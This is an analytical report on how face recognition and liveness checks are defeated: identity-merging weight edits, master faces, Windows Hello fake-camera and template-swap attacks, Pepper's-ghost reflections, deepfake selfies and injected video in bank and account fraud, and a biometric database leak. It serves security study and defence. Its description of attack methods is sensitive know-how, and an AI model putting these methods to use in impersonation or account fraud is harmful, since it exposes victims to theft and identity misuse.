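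The two results are compatible. Shmelkin and colleagues showed that some older networks had crowded regions that an attacker with access to the network could find. Terhörst and colleagues showed that these regions do not carry over well to other networks, so an attacker could not rely on them against an unknown system. The 2026 study *Casting the Net!* came to a similar conclusion about earlier attacks. The evidence that master faces are a practical danger is therefore much weaker than the evidence for morphs, which have to match only two people and which criminals already use. An attacker using a master face would also have to get an artificial face past the liveness check, while the holder of a morphed passport shows his own face.

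### Merging two people inside the network

Someone who can change the face recogniser can make it treat two people as the same person without altering any photograph. Zehavi and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, did this by editing a small part of a network's weights, with no further training.

Let *c_A* and *c_B* be the average embeddings of two chosen people. The edit removes the one direction that separates them:

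$$f'(x)=f(x)-\big(d\cdot f(x)\big)\,d,\qquad d=\frac{c_A-c_B}{\lVert c_A-c_B\rVert}$$

Both averages then become the same point, which lies in the direction of the ideal morph. If photographs are 30 degrees from their averages, a picture of one person would score about 0.6 against a picture of the other, enough to pass a threshold of 0.52. Unrelated faces are barely affected, because they have almost no component along *d*.

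The same method can make a person unrecognisable. If *d* is the person's average embedding, the edit removes what all their photographs have in common. Only their differences remain, and these point in unrelated directions, so the network treats two photographs of the person as photographs of different people.

Zehavi and Shamir tested both edits on a FaceNet-based system. After they edited it to merge Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, who look nothing alike, it matched photos of the two actors more than 90% of the time. When they edited it to separate photos of the same celebrity, it failed to match over 95% of the pairs. Accuracy on other people fell by less than half a percentage point.

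An attacker needs write access to the model, so the attacker is probably an insider, a dishonest supplier or an intruder who replaces the file. Live enrolment does not prevent the attack, because the reference pictures are genuine. Standard accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal the change unless they include the chosen people. An operator can check that the installed weights match those the supplier delivered, but this does not help if the supplier made the edit.

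## Windows Hello and phone face unlock: fake faces, fake cameras and swapped templates

Windows Hello, the sign-in system in Microsoft Windows, lets people unlock a computer by looking at its camera. *Windows Hello for Business* (2025), a series on the German security company ERNW's blog, Insinuator, recounts how researchers at the security company SySS got in with a paper printout in 2017. SySS's *Biometricks* reports that the attack worked on a Surface Pro 4 tablet even with Microsoft's "Enhanced Anti-Spoofing" setting on.

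The face matcher worked correctly, because the printout showed the user's face and its embedding belonged close to the user's template. An image classifier only has to identify what a picture shows, but a sign-in system also has to establish that the user is at the computer now. The similarity score cannot establish this, because a good copy scores about as high as the person. A stricter threshold or a more accurate network therefore does little against a photograph. The system needs a separate check for a live face. It also has to protect the camera and the stored templates, because a fake in either place defeats both checks.

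### Phones that open for a photograph

The Dutch consumer organisation Consumentenbond tests phones by holding a photo of the owner in front of the camera. NL Times' *Dutch watchdog finds most smartphones can be unlocked with just a picture* (2026) reports that this unlocked 92 of 133 models on sale, or 69%, compared with 43% three years earlier. Even Samsung's 1,250-euro S25 Ultra failed. Apple and Google were the only brands to pass on every device tested. The percentages count models rather than phones in use, so a brand with many cheap models has a large effect on them. Motorola, Oppo and Redmi together made 53 of the 92 models that failed. Many of the phones that failed display a warning that face unlock is less secure than a PIN.

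Many Android phones now offer face unlock, but Kasiya (2026) points out in *What's The Difference Between Apple Face ID And Android Face Unlock?* that it works completely differently from Apple's Face ID. An ordinary front camera records a flat picture. Face ID projects tens of thousands of infrared dots onto the face and calculates the depth of each from where it appears in the camera image, a technique known as structured light. The projector and the camera sit a short distance *b* apart, so a dot on a surface at distance *Z* appears shifted by

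$$d=\frac{f\,b}{Z}$$

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is 25 mm and *f* is 600 pixels. A dot on a cheek 300 mm away shifts by 50 pixels, and a dot on the tip of the nose, 25 mm closer, by about 55. On a photograph held flat at 300 mm, both dots shift by 50. Tilting the photograph doesn't help the attacker, because on any flat surface the shift changes evenly from one side to the other, with no bump for the nose. A mask does have a nose, so depth alone cannot rule one out.

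Apple's foldable iPhone Duo lacks the dot projector. In November 2026 Apple added a simpler face unlock to a test version of its software, and a blogger published a video in which a photo opened the phone, according to *博主实测翻车* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. One video of unfinished software is weak evidence about the final product, but the result is unsurprising for a phone that does not measure depth. Apple has limited what an intruder would gain. The feature opens only the outer screen of the folded phone, and after 45 minutes without an unlock the phone requires a fingerprint or passcode. Payments and saved passwords still require a fingerprint, as iMore's *iPhone Duo gets face unlock in iOS 27.3 beta* (2026) reports. Consumentenbond published its results four months before this feature appeared, so Apple's clean record in those tests does not cover it.

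A phone can reject a photograph without depth hardware. Google's recent phones have no dot projector, but they passed the Dutch test with an ordinary front camera and software.

### What a liveness check looks for

Presentation attack detection (PAD) has to find a physical difference between a person and a copy. Texture is the easiest cue to capture, because any camera can record it. A print consists of ink dots and loses fine detail. A screen has a grid of pixels that can interfere with the camera's grid and produce wavy stripes. A neural network can learn these traces from examples, but they become fainter as printers and screens improve, and a blurred picture hides them.

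Face recognition systems can also check for motion. A live face blinks and makes small movements, and when the head turns, the nose and ears move across the image by different amounts, whereas a photograph moves as one flat sheet. A video of the victim also contains blinks and head movements, so some systems add challenge and response, which requires the user to turn or blink on request. If the software asks for three movements, each chosen at random from four, a prerecorded video has a 1 in 64 chance of showing the right sequence. This does not stop software that animates the victim's face on demand, or a person in a mask who follows the instructions.

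Windows Hello uses a near-infrared camera, as Microsoft's *Windows Hello face authentication* explains. Ordinary screens emit almost no near-infrared light, so a face on a phone or tablet appears to the camera as a dark rectangle. Paper does reflect infrared, which is why a print was a better candidate for fooling the camera in 2017. Faces also look very different in infrared and in colour, so a portrait copied from social media is a poor substitute for an infrared picture.

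Each cue rules out only some fakes, so manufacturers combine several cues. But every additional check can also reject a genuine user who wears glasses, sits in bright sunlight or cannot turn her head.

### Two error rates and the artefacts behind them

Testers describe a PAD system by two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that it accepts as live. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of live users that it rejects as fakes. PAD software usually gives a score, and moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other, as with FMR and FNMR. Either rate can mislead on its own, because a system that rejects everybody has an APCER of zero.

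For an attacker with a good photograph of the owner, the chance of getting in is roughly

$$P(\text{accepted})\approx(1-\mathrm{FNMR})\times\mathrm{APCER}_{\text{photo}}$$

if the two checks fail independently. FMR does not appear in this formula, so Apple's random-match figure of less than 1 in 1 million for Face ID would be just as true of a phone that opened for every photo of its owner. Suppose a phone had that FMR, an FNMR of 1% and a liveness check that missed one photo in 20. A photo would then work about 5% of the time, or 50,000 times as often as a stranger's face. Face ID resists photographs because it measures depth, and that needs its own test.

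The APCER in the formula applies only to photographs. If a test uses 45 prints, 45 screens and 10 masks, and the detector stops every print and screen but accepts every mask, the average APCER is 10%, but an attacker who reads the results and buys a mask succeeds every time. Testers therefore report the rate separately for each kind of artefact. Even if none of 300 prints gets through, the true rate for such prints could still be about 1%, and the test provides no information about kinds of fake that the testers didn't try.

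In NIST's 2023 evaluation of PAD software, results depended heavily on the artefact. The evaluation tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on nine kinds of artefact, using ordinary camera images without infrared or depth. Some developers' algorithms could detect two or three kinds well, but none could detect all nine. An FMR is easier to generalise than these results, because testers can draw a large sample of people and expect future strangers to resemble them. They can't sample future fakes in the same way, because an attacker picks one after the product is on sale and may even tune it against the recognition and liveness models together.

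### Ghost Attack: a face reflected in glass

In October 2026, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, tested an artefact that no existing collection of fakes included. They borrowed a nineteenth-century stage trick known as Pepper's ghost. A sheet of glass stands at an angle between the camera and the attacker, and a screen outside the camera's view displays the victim's face. The camera records the attacker through the glass and the victim's reflection on top:

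$$I_{\text{captured}}=(1-R)\,I_{\text{attacker}}+R\,I_{\text{ghost}}$$

The glass reflected about 9% of the light, so the reflected face is faint unless the screen is much brighter than the attacker. The researchers varied the brightness of the screen relative to the attacker from equal to 10 times as bright. At 10 times, the two faces contribute almost equally, and the picture resembles a digital morph, though it is produced optically. The attacker needs no access to the recognition software.

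The study covers 100 identities and 8,482 video frames, which the researchers ran through five open face matchers, three PAD models and four morph detectors. The matchers test impersonation most directly. The table shows how often each matcher accepted a frame as the person in the reflection, and how often as someone in neither picture.

| Matcher | Accepted as the target, FMR 5% | Accepted as the target, FMR 1% | Accepted as a third person, FMR 1% |
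|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.47% | 0.00% | 0.04% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 5.52% | 0.00% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 7.26% | 0.00% |
| VGG-Face | 6.07% | 2.84% | 0.38% |
| ArcFace | 6.73% | 0.00% | 13.46% |

Fitzsimmons and Czajka emphasise a higher figure, 32.75% for ArcFace at an FMR of 5%. In about three quarters of those cases, however, ArcFace accepted the frame as a third person, which does not help an attacker who wants a particular victim's account. At an FMR of 5%, one stranger in 20 would match a given person without any attack, so 9.30% is less than twice the rate for strangers. The 7.26% for buffalo_l at an FMR of 1% is better evidence because it is about seven times the rate for strangers. These comparisons are approximate because the researchers set the thresholds using faces from other collections.

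The per-frame rates also understate the attack in one respect, since they average over all brightness levels, including frames with no ghost. In 27 of the 100 videos, buffalo_l accepted at least one frame as the target at an FMR of 1%. This matters for a door or kiosk that keeps checking new frames until one matches. The ghost was better at hiding the person behind the glass than at making them pass as the target. At the same FMR, the matchers failed to recognise that person in 43% to 74% of frames, although MagFace, which had the highest rate, also rejected 15% of genuine pictures without a ghost.

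The three PAD models accepted between 80% and 96% of frames with a strong ghost, but this is much weaker evidence than it looks because no living person took part. To make the experiment repeatable, the researchers displayed photographs of the "attackers" on a laptop screen and treated them as live faces. A photograph on a screen is itself a presentation attack, so a good PAD model should have rejected it even without a ghost.

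| PAD model | Accepted with no ghost | Accepted with a strong ghost |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 94.25% | 96.27% |
| DeepPixBiS | 89.75% | 79.80% |
| DeepFace | 95.00% | 87.60% |

Two of the three models accepted fewer frames when the ghost was present, so they responded to it slightly. The experiment mainly shows that these models are bad at recognising screens. Fitzsimmons and Czajka expect the same results with people, but real skin and natural movement could make the ghost easier or harder to detect.

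The morph detectors missed between 16% and 61% of the ghost frames at a strict setting. The researchers trained these detectors themselves because the published ones they requested were unavailable. Two of the four caught every ordinary digital morph in a comparison set but missed 20% and 50% of the ghosts, which fits NIST's finding that morph detectors do badly on unfamiliar kinds of morph. Another also missed every digital morph, so its failure on ghosts is not evidence that ghosts are harder to detect.

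No test used infrared or depth-sensing hardware, and an FMR of 1% is 10,000 times higher than the one Apple states for Face ID. A depth sensor might well accept the scene, because the attacker's own face is behind the glass, but an infrared camera would probably not record the ghost, because it comes from an ordinary screen. The attack is therefore a better reason to add reflections to PAD tests than to worry about Face ID or Windows Hello. Kiosks and door locks with a plain colour camera and a loose threshold are more plausible targets.

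### A camera that anyone could imitate

A PAD check examines the camera's output, so it depends on the camera being genuine. In 2021 researchers at the security company CyberArk found that Windows Hello accepted pictures from any USB device that identified itself as a compatible camera. The USB standard lets each device describe itself and gives the computer no way to verify the description.

*Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery* (Tsarfati, 2023) describes a device the team built to imitate such a camera and send infrared pictures of the user that they had taken earlier. Windows Hello used only the infrared pictures, so the computer unlocked even though the accompanying colour pictures showed the cartoon character SpongeBob. One genuine infrared picture of the user was enough, so the liveness check added little once the attackers controlled the input.

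Windows had in effect treated the camera as proof that the face was present. An intruder can imitate a USB keyboard too, but would still need a password that only the user knows. A fake camera has to supply a picture of the user's face, which the user shows to everybody.

Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021) confirms the flaw and says an attacker would need possession of the computer, custom hardware and an infrared image of an enrolled user. CyberArk knew of no real attacks, but thought the method could suit an attacker targeting a particular journalist, activist or scientist. In July 2021, Microsoft released an update that restricts Windows Hello to trusted cameras. For new users, Windows trusts the camera they enrol with. Administrators can also block all external cameras from face sign-in.

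CyberArk judged the update incomplete. In August 2021, Tsarfati added that an attacker could still succeed by duplicating an external camera the computer already trusted. Blocking external cameras prevents this attack but excludes people who work with a separate monitor and webcam. In April 2025, Microsoft fixed another flaw that allowed local spoofing of Windows Hello. STAR Labs' *Windows Hello* (2025) lists the flaw as difficult to exploit and not known to have been used.

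### Swapping the face on file

Four years after the camera attack, Baptiste David and Tillmann Osswald of ERNW got into other people's accounts with a real camera and a live face. They examined Windows Hello for Business, the version for companies, in a project for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Insinuator describes their demonstration on a computer with two enrolled users, an administrator of that machine and someone with an account on the company's network. The researchers swapped the account names attached to the two templates, and each user's face then opened the other's account.

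The administrator's live face matched his own template, which the database now listed under somebody else's name. As with a morphed passport, only the reference was false. This attack does not need a blended image, however, because the attacker can store an unaltered template of his own face. In a follow-up, Insinuator reports that David and Osswald also inserted a template from a different computer, so the attacker never has to enrol on the victim's machine.

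Windows encrypts the templates, but it has to read them before anyone has signed in and without a secret from the user. Everything needed to work out the key is therefore on the computer, where an administrator can get at it. The database also holds a checksum meant to reveal tampering, but anyone who can decrypt and edit the database can calculate a new one. An administrator can also read the templates, which may be enough to rebuild a usable face by template inversion.

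The attack requires administrator rights, and someone who has them can already read the files on the computer and install spyware. The attack also lets him sign in to the company network as the victim and reach servers he may have no right to use. When a face matches, Windows releases a cryptographic key that belongs to that user, and the computer's security chip (the TPM) uses it to sign the login request. The company's server checks the signature but has to rely on the computer to identify the face. According to Insinuator, Dirk-jan Mollema and Ceri Coburn showed in 2024 that an administrator could also sign in as any enrolled user without touching the templates, by decrypting the data that guards the key.

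David and Osswald reported the swap to Microsoft but did not expect a fix, since Microsoft had left similar problems alone and already offered an optional protection. They argue that moving the templates into the TPM, or encrypting them with a key from it, would not help, because Windows would still have to retrieve them without a secret from the user. A PIN avoids the problem because the user supplies it at each login, and Windows uses it to unlock the key. Face recognition software would have to derive a key from the face to do the same. That is difficult because the key must be identical every time, and pictures of the same face always differ slightly. Researchers have worked on such schemes for years, but adopting one would mean redesigning much of Windows Hello.

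### Isolating the camera and the templates

To counter both attacks, Microsoft already offers an optional mode that isolates face recognition from the rest of Windows, including its administrators. *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security* explains that the matching software runs in a protected area of memory. The camera writes its pictures directly into that area, and only software there can use the keys that encrypt the templates. A fake USB camera therefore cannot send images to the matching software, and an administrator can copy the template file but cannot decrypt or usefully edit it.

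This protection needs a suitable built-in camera, specific chips and firmware from the manufacturer. Microsoft enables it by default on its Copilot+ PCs, though some lack a compatible sensor. The protection does not support external cameras, but since 2023 users have been able to switch it off to sign in with one. On a shared computer, the weakest setup among the users determines the protection for everyone.

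The BSI published ERNW's full analysis in July 2026, as Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business full report has been released* (2026) announced. *Windows Hello Under the Microscope* (2026), a summary by the IT company Fame Systems, says that the BSI recommends the isolated mode but found very few sensors that fully support it. Without that mode, the BSI considers a sufficiently long PIN partly safer than a face against an attacker with administrator rights, provided the TPM limits the number of guesses. Windows Hello still protects well against phishing, because users have no password to give away.

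The BSI also advises companies to enrol only one person per computer, which keeps a dishonest administrator from collecting several colleagues' accounts on one machine. The enrolled person is still at risk, because the administrator can replace that person's template with his own.

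## ABN AMRO: accounts opened with stolen documents and altered selfies

Someone who opens a bank account on a phone supplies both the reference picture and the selfie that has to match it, so he can put a false face on file without the administrator rights an attacker would need in Windows Hello. In 2025 a 34-year-old Dutchman used altered selfies to open 47 accounts in other people's names at ABN AMRO, one of the largest banks in the Netherlands. The Amsterdam district court sentenced him on 17 June 2026 to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, according to Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026), which summarizes a report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS. Press reports in March had put the number of accounts at 46, and nobody has publicly explained the difference.

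### How the fraud worked

The man used real people's identity documents. He got some from social media, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*, a report on the March hearing. Others came from people who answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam on Marktplaats, a Dutch site for private sales, and sent copies of their documents when asked. The flat did not exist, according to iProov (2026), a company that sells face verification. Brightside's *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, an account by a security training company, mentions older data breaches as a third source.

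ABN AMRO's app asked applicants to photograph a passport or identity card and take a selfie, and software compared the two faces. The man submitted doctored pictures of his own face, which both companies describe as blends of his features with those of the person on the document.

One application combined a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man. According to Brightside, the software accepted the pair, but a human reviewer noticed the mismatch. The bank then investigated and found the other accounts. iProov reports that border police later stopped the man, who was carrying envelopes of debit cards and PINs and dozens of fake identity documents. He had asked ChatGPT how banks verify identity and how to get around the checks, but he made the pictures with other software.

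Criminals used the accounts for bank-helpdesk fraud, among other things, according to Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026). In this kind of fraud, a caller pretends to work for the victim's bank and persuades the victim to transfer money, which the caller can receive in an account under a third person's name. Security cameras also recorded the man depositing large amounts of cash, which prosecutors linked to money laundering.

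He told the court that he knew nothing about the deepfakes, and that he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos while somebody else controlled his computer remotely and produced the images. In March prosecutors asked for the sentence he later received and for €6,240 in compensation to the bank, but the court ordered further investigation before deciding. In June it awarded the bank just over €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). The court rejected his denial by convicting him, but many of the details above come from the prosecution's case in March or from the two companies' accounts, and the court may not have established all of them.

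### Both pictures come from a stranger

A phone's owner enrols in person, using a camera that the manufacturer chose and built in. At every later login the phone only has to decide whether the same person has come back. A bank that opens an account remotely has never seen the applicant. It accepts his selfie *x* against the portrait *d* on his document when

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x),f(d)\big)\ge\tau$$

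and the applicant supplies *x*, *d* and the camera. Raising the threshold τ does little to stop him. If he could submit a copy of the document portrait as his selfie, the similarity would be close to 1 and would pass any threshold the bank could use. A match therefore shows only that the two pictures agree. The bank also needs to know that the document is genuine and that a camera has just recorded *x* from a live face.

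The man in Amsterdam altered the selfie to match the document, but a fraudster can also alter the document to match his own face. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Banking fraudster sentenced* describes a British case in which fraudsters put their own photographs into genuine passports that carried other people's details, then uploaded matching selfies and videos. One of them, who submitted applications on 90 occasions, was sentenced to three years in prison. A liveness check offers little protection against this method because the fraudster can show his own live face, so the document check has to catch the altered passport.

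Reading the passport's chip would help against both methods. The issuing state signs the portrait on the chip, so a fraudster cannot replace it without invalidating the signature. A scan sent to a supposed landlord does not include the chip, so a fraudster would also need the physical document, as well as a selfie that matches its portrait. The check would not stop someone who steals or borrows a passport, and it would exclude applicants whose phone cannot read a chip or whose document does not have one.

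A bank can also ask for evidence unrelated to the face. When ABN AMRO introduced sign-up by phone, it required a payment of one cent as well as the selfie and the document photo, according to Biometric Update's *ABN Amro banking customers can confirm ID with a selfie*. A payment from an existing account connects the applicant to a bank that has already checked its customer, though this evidence would be weaker if that account were fraudulent too. Nobody has reported whether the 2025 procedure still included this step.

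### What a face swap does to the embedding

A face swap keeps the pose, expression, lighting and background of one person's picture and replaces the features that identify the person. Many published face-swap networks learn to do this with the help of a face recogniser. Given a picture *x* of the fraudster and a picture *v* of the victim, the network *G* produces a new picture, and training minimises a loss of the form

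$$L=1-\cos\big(f(G(x,v)),\,f(v)\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{attributes}}(G(x,v),\,x)$$

The first part falls as the new picture's embedding approaches the victim's. The second part keeps the pose, lighting and background of *x*, and λ sets its weight. The first part is the same quantity an attacker minimises when optimising adversarial glasses against an embedding network. The face-swap developer minimises it once, over many faces, and a user can then apply the finished program to new victims without retraining it or knowing what an embedding is. Nobody has said publicly which program the Amsterdam man used or how its makers trained it.

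A blend can pass the matcher while keeping much of the fraudster's own face, which would explain how a picture of a man matched a woman's document. The matcher compares a similarity score with a threshold and does not separately check whether the two people appear to be the same sex. A bank could easily add such a check, but it would catch only the clumsiest fakes and would wrongly stop some genuine customers.

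Blending also leaves a trace across accounts. Suppose each selfie combines the fraudster's embedding *a* with a different victim's embedding *v_i*, and that all these faces are unrelated:

$$m_i=\alpha\,a+\beta\,v_i,\qquad \alpha^2+\beta^2=1$$

Each selfie then has similarity β with its own document and α² with every other selfie in the series. With an equal blend, each selfie scores 0.71 with its document and 0.5 with any other selfie in the series. Selfies from two different customers should score close to zero, so a bank that compared new selfies with recent ones might notice that dozens of supposedly different customers resembled one another. Forty-seven accounts form 1,081 pairs, so the pattern would be hard to mistake for chance even if no single pair passed a strict threshold.

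The more closely each altered selfie matches its stolen document, the less the fraudster's selfies resemble one another. If each selfie reaches a similarity of 0.9 with its document, the selfies have a similarity of only 0.19 with one another. Searching all of a bank's customers for similar selfies would also produce many false matches. Comparing only recent applications, or those that share a device or address, would produce fewer.

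### Fake pictures that never pass through the lens

Nobody has established publicly how the Amsterdam selfies reached the bank. The man may have uploaded the altered pictures as files, held them up to the phone's camera (a presentation attack), or fed them into the app in place of the camera's output (an injection attack).

Presentation attack detection (PAD) can miss injected video even if it detects screens and prints very well. Let *C* be what a camera does to a scene, *D* the effect of printing or displaying a picture, and *v* the fake.

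| What the applicant does | What the software receives | Traces of a print or screen |
|---|---|---|
| Looks into the camera | *C*(live face) | No |
| Holds up the fake | *C*(*D*(*v*)) | Yes |
| Injects the fake | *v* | No |

A PAD network trained on the first two rows learns to recognise the traces of *D*. An injected file has not passed through *D*, so it lacks those traces. If the fake began as a real video of the fraudster, it also contains the natural movement and camera noise of a live recording, at least outside the swapped area. A PAD model may still detect faults in the swap, but a test with printed photographs doesn't measure how well it detects them.

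The USB device that fooled Windows Hello in 2021 was a hardware version of the same attack. Software can also imitate a camera, and video-call users install such programs for harmless reasons. American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security* reports that criminals can buy everything they need for less than $300, including software that feeds deepfake video into live identity checks.

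Defences against injection examine either the picture itself or the route it took. To check the route, an app can look for software cameras, use the phone's operating system to confirm that nobody has modified the app, and have protected hardware sign the images. Microsoft can require an approved built-in camera for its isolated version of Windows Hello. A bank has less control because its applicants use many kinds of phones and computers, and fraudsters can tamper with their own devices. A web browser usually gives the bank less evidence about the camera than a phone app does.

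Software can check the picture for signs that it was generated, or set a challenge that an attacker can't predict. For example, the phone's screen might flash a random series of colours, which should reflect from a real face in the same order. With eight flashes and four possible colours, a video prepared in advance has a 1 in 65,536 chance of containing the right sequence. This works well against recordings, but software that generates the face during the check could try to add the reflections. The defender then has to detect small errors in their colour, shape or timing, and a bright room makes the reflections harder to check, even in honest customers' videos.

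### An arrest in Spain and a police case in China

Two other cases from the summer of 2026 involve live or moving video. Neither had led to a reported conviction, so the details are allegations or police statements.

Spain's national police arrested a man in Murcia whose face-changing software had failed during a check, Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* (2026) reported on 11 August. He allegedly made 38 attempts to obtain digital certificates in 30 people's names, according to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026). These certificates let people prove their identity online and sign documents with legal effect. A fraudster who obtains one can sign repeatedly as the victim without passing another face check.

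The checks took place by live video. Police allege that the man used deepfake software, altered photographs and forged documents, and that he used special lighting to imitate the documents' security features. The software briefly stopped working and exposed his real face to the camera. Police also linked him to more than 320 phone lines on 24 devices, many of them registered under stolen identities. How many of the 38 attempts succeeded is not public.

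Live video gives a face swap many chances to fail. A five-minute call at 25 frames a second contains 7,500 frames. If the software failed on 1 frame in 10,000, independently each time, the chance of at least one failure during the call would be

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{7500}\approx 53\%$$

Over 38 such calls, at least one failure would be almost certain, though a person or software would still have to notice it. A fraudster who only has to submit a still selfie can make many versions and send the best one.

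In the Chinese case, police in Jiaozhou, Shandong province, said they had broken up a group that registered and sold more than 80,000 verified social media accounts. According to the police account in *Chinese Netizens Face Escalating Cyber Threats as Fraudsters Deploy AI Face-Swapping* (2026), a report by the news site ChinaTechNews, the group bought names, national identity numbers and photographs for less than two dollars per person. It used AI software to turn the photographs into videos of people blinking and moving their heads, then injected the videos into the apps' identity checks. Buyers used the accounts to avoid restrictions on speech and to send users to gambling and pornography sites abroad.

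This method supplies the blinks and head movements that a simple liveness check looks for. Unlike a face swap, it doesn't need a fraudster's face, so it can run on servers with nobody in front of a camera, which makes a very large number of accounts feasible. Even if each of the 80,000 accounts had used a different profile, the personal data would have cost less than $160,000.

| Case | Legal status | What the accused sought | Face shown to the system |
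|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Conviction, June 2026 | Bank accounts, 47 opened | Altered selfies |
| Murcia | Arrest, August 2026 | Digital certificates, 38 alleged attempts | Face swap during live video |
| Jiaozhou | Police statement, summer 2026 | Social media accounts, over 80,000 alleged | Injected video made from stolen photographs |

The more an account is worth to an attacker, the stronger the defence has to be. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an account costs *c*/*p* on average. At $2 per attempt, a check that stops 95% of attempts raises the average cost of an account from $2 to $40. That may be enough to make a trade in cheap social media accounts unprofitable, but a bank account that can receive thousands of stolen euros would still be worth $40. A limit on attempts per document or device would then matter more.

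### What independent tests cover

In 2023, the US Department of Homeland Security began a series of trials called the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration. The trials separately tested how well products could tell genuine identity documents from fake ones, match a selfie to the document portrait, and distinguish a live face from an artefact. Performance varied widely between products, so a buyer cannot assume that a typical product does all three well.

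Testing the tasks separately shows which check let a fraud through. The altered passports in the British case would be a problem for the document check, while the altered selfies in Amsterdam were a problem for the checks on the selfie. It also shows what the whole process costs honest applicants. If, for illustration, the document check wrongly rejects 5%, the face match 2% and the liveness check 3%, and these errors are independent, the combined loss is

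$$1-0.95\times0.98\times0.97\approx9.7\%$$

The department's liveness trials used presentation attacks, so a good result is little evidence that a product can stop injected video like that in the Jiaozhou case. A separate European technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers injection tests. It distinguishes the method of getting false data into the system from the false data itself, such as a face swap or an animated photograph. Testers need to try different combinations of the two, because a product may block one kind of software camera but accept the same deepfake by another route, or recognise an old face-swap program but miss a new one.

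iProov lists the specification's "High" level and Level 4 of a scheme run by the testing company Ingenium as benchmarks that buyers should expect. Such a certificate is better evidence than a vendor's own test, but it applies to the version the laboratory examined and the attacks its staff tried. It doesn't show that a bank installed the product correctly, or that the bank would notice a forged document. A fraudster can also choose newer software after the test, as with morph detectors.

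### Counting attacks

iProov says that injection attacks on Apple's iOS rose by 1,151% in the second half of 2025 compared with a year earlier. This means that the number became about 12.5 times as large, but the company's account of the Amsterdam case gives no starting figure. An increase from 2 attacks to 25 would fit, and so would one from 20,000 to 250,000.

Even with a starting figure, a vendor's count would be hard to interpret. It rises when the vendor gains customers or improves its detector, and one fraudster who retries a thousand times may count as a thousand attacks. False alarms can also outnumber real attacks. Suppose a vendor checks a million sessions, 100 of which are attacks. A detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 honest sessions reports about 1,090 attacks, only 90 of them real. The count would be more useful if the vendor also published the number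 of sessions, the number of attackers, and how many alarms investigators had confirmed.

Companies that sell deepfake detection also profit from alarming numbers, as Brightside points out. They include those that attribute about one in five biometric fraud attempts to deepfakes. Brightside treats the figures as a sign that the problem is growing, not as a precise measure. It sells anti-fraud training, so it has a commercial interest too, but its criticism of the methods is sound. Reports of an increase from several vendors are weak evidence if all of them gained customers and improved their detectors at the same time.

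Public incident databases have other problems. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the Spanish arrest as *AI Deepfake Used for Identity Fraud Uncovered After System Malfunction in Murcia* (2026). The entry has a summary labelled as AI-generated, which states the allegations as facts and gives the number of identities as "over 30", while SC Media reports 30. The entry helps readers find the case but adds no independent evidence. Counting entries would also treat the 47 accounts in Amsterdam and the alleged 80,000 in Jiaozhou as one incident each.

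Convictions are more reliable because a court has tested the evidence, but they are few and come late. They also leave out fraudsters who were never caught. In Amsterdam and Murcia, a visible mistake exposed the fraud. A fraudster with better pictures might have continued for longer, so the known cases probably make the technique look clumsier than it is.

### Criminal methods and the research literature

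None of the three cases is known to have involved an adversarial example in the usual research sense, a picture with small changes calculated to mislead a particular network. In experiments by Tong and colleagues, such changes rarely achieved impersonation when the attacker knew little about the network. Researchers usually keep these changes small so that people will not notice them, but a fraudster facing automated software can replace the whole face.

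A face swap is also more likely to work on a network the attacker hasn't practised on. Optimised noise often exploits details of the practice network, whereas a swap or an animated photograph contains features that really resemble the victim's, and any good recogniser is supposed to respond to those. Similarly, simple blends of two faces transferred to other networks better than morphs fitted to a single network. Making the matcher resistant to small perturbations would therefore probably not have stopped the Amsterdam fraud.

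A criminal could in principle combine the two approaches by making small adversarial changes to a face swap before injecting it. Zhou and colleagues optimised pictures to fool a recogniser and a liveness model at the same time. Injection would remove the main practical obstacle, because the changes would not have to survive printing or a camera. Such small changes would also be hard to find afterwards. Investigators who saw only the selfie might record it as an ordinary deepfake, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

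## The BioStar 2 breach: what can be replaced when face data leak

The Amsterdam fraudster had to collect his victims' documents, but a company that stores faces can leak thousands of them at once. In August 2019 security researchers Noam Rotem and Ran Locar found that they could read the database of BioStar 2 in a web browser. BioStar 2, made by the South Korean company Suprema, unlocks doors for people who present a face or a fingerprint.

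The researchers' report, vpnMentor's *Data Breach in Biometric Security Platform Affecting Millions of Users* (2019), describes a database of 27.8 million records, or 23 gigabytes. The database held fingerprints, facial recognition data and pictures of users, along with home addresses, security clearances, plaintext passwords and logs of who had entered which area. Rotem and Locar found the database on 5 August and contacted Suprema on 7 August, and the company closed it on 13 August.

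The administrators' accounts were the most urgent danger. According to vpnMentor, an intruder could have used them to add himself as a new user or to put his own fingerprint on file under an employee's name, much like the template swap in Windows Hello. Suprema's customers could remove this danger by changing their passwords, but they could not change the leaked faces and fingerprints.

### How much was open

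A single employee who comes and goes every day can generate many of the 27.8 million records, so the total is a poor guide to the number of people affected. The researchers estimated that the database held over a million fingerprints. BBC News' *Biostar 2* reports that they avoided downloading everything for ethical reasons. Instead, they took hundreds of samples and used Suprema's software to turn about six of them into visible prints. Steven Murdoch of University College London, who was not involved, thought it reasonable to estimate the total from a sample. For example, if 100 files picked at random all contain fingerprints, one can be 95% confident that at least 97% of all the files do. The researchers gave no figure for faces.

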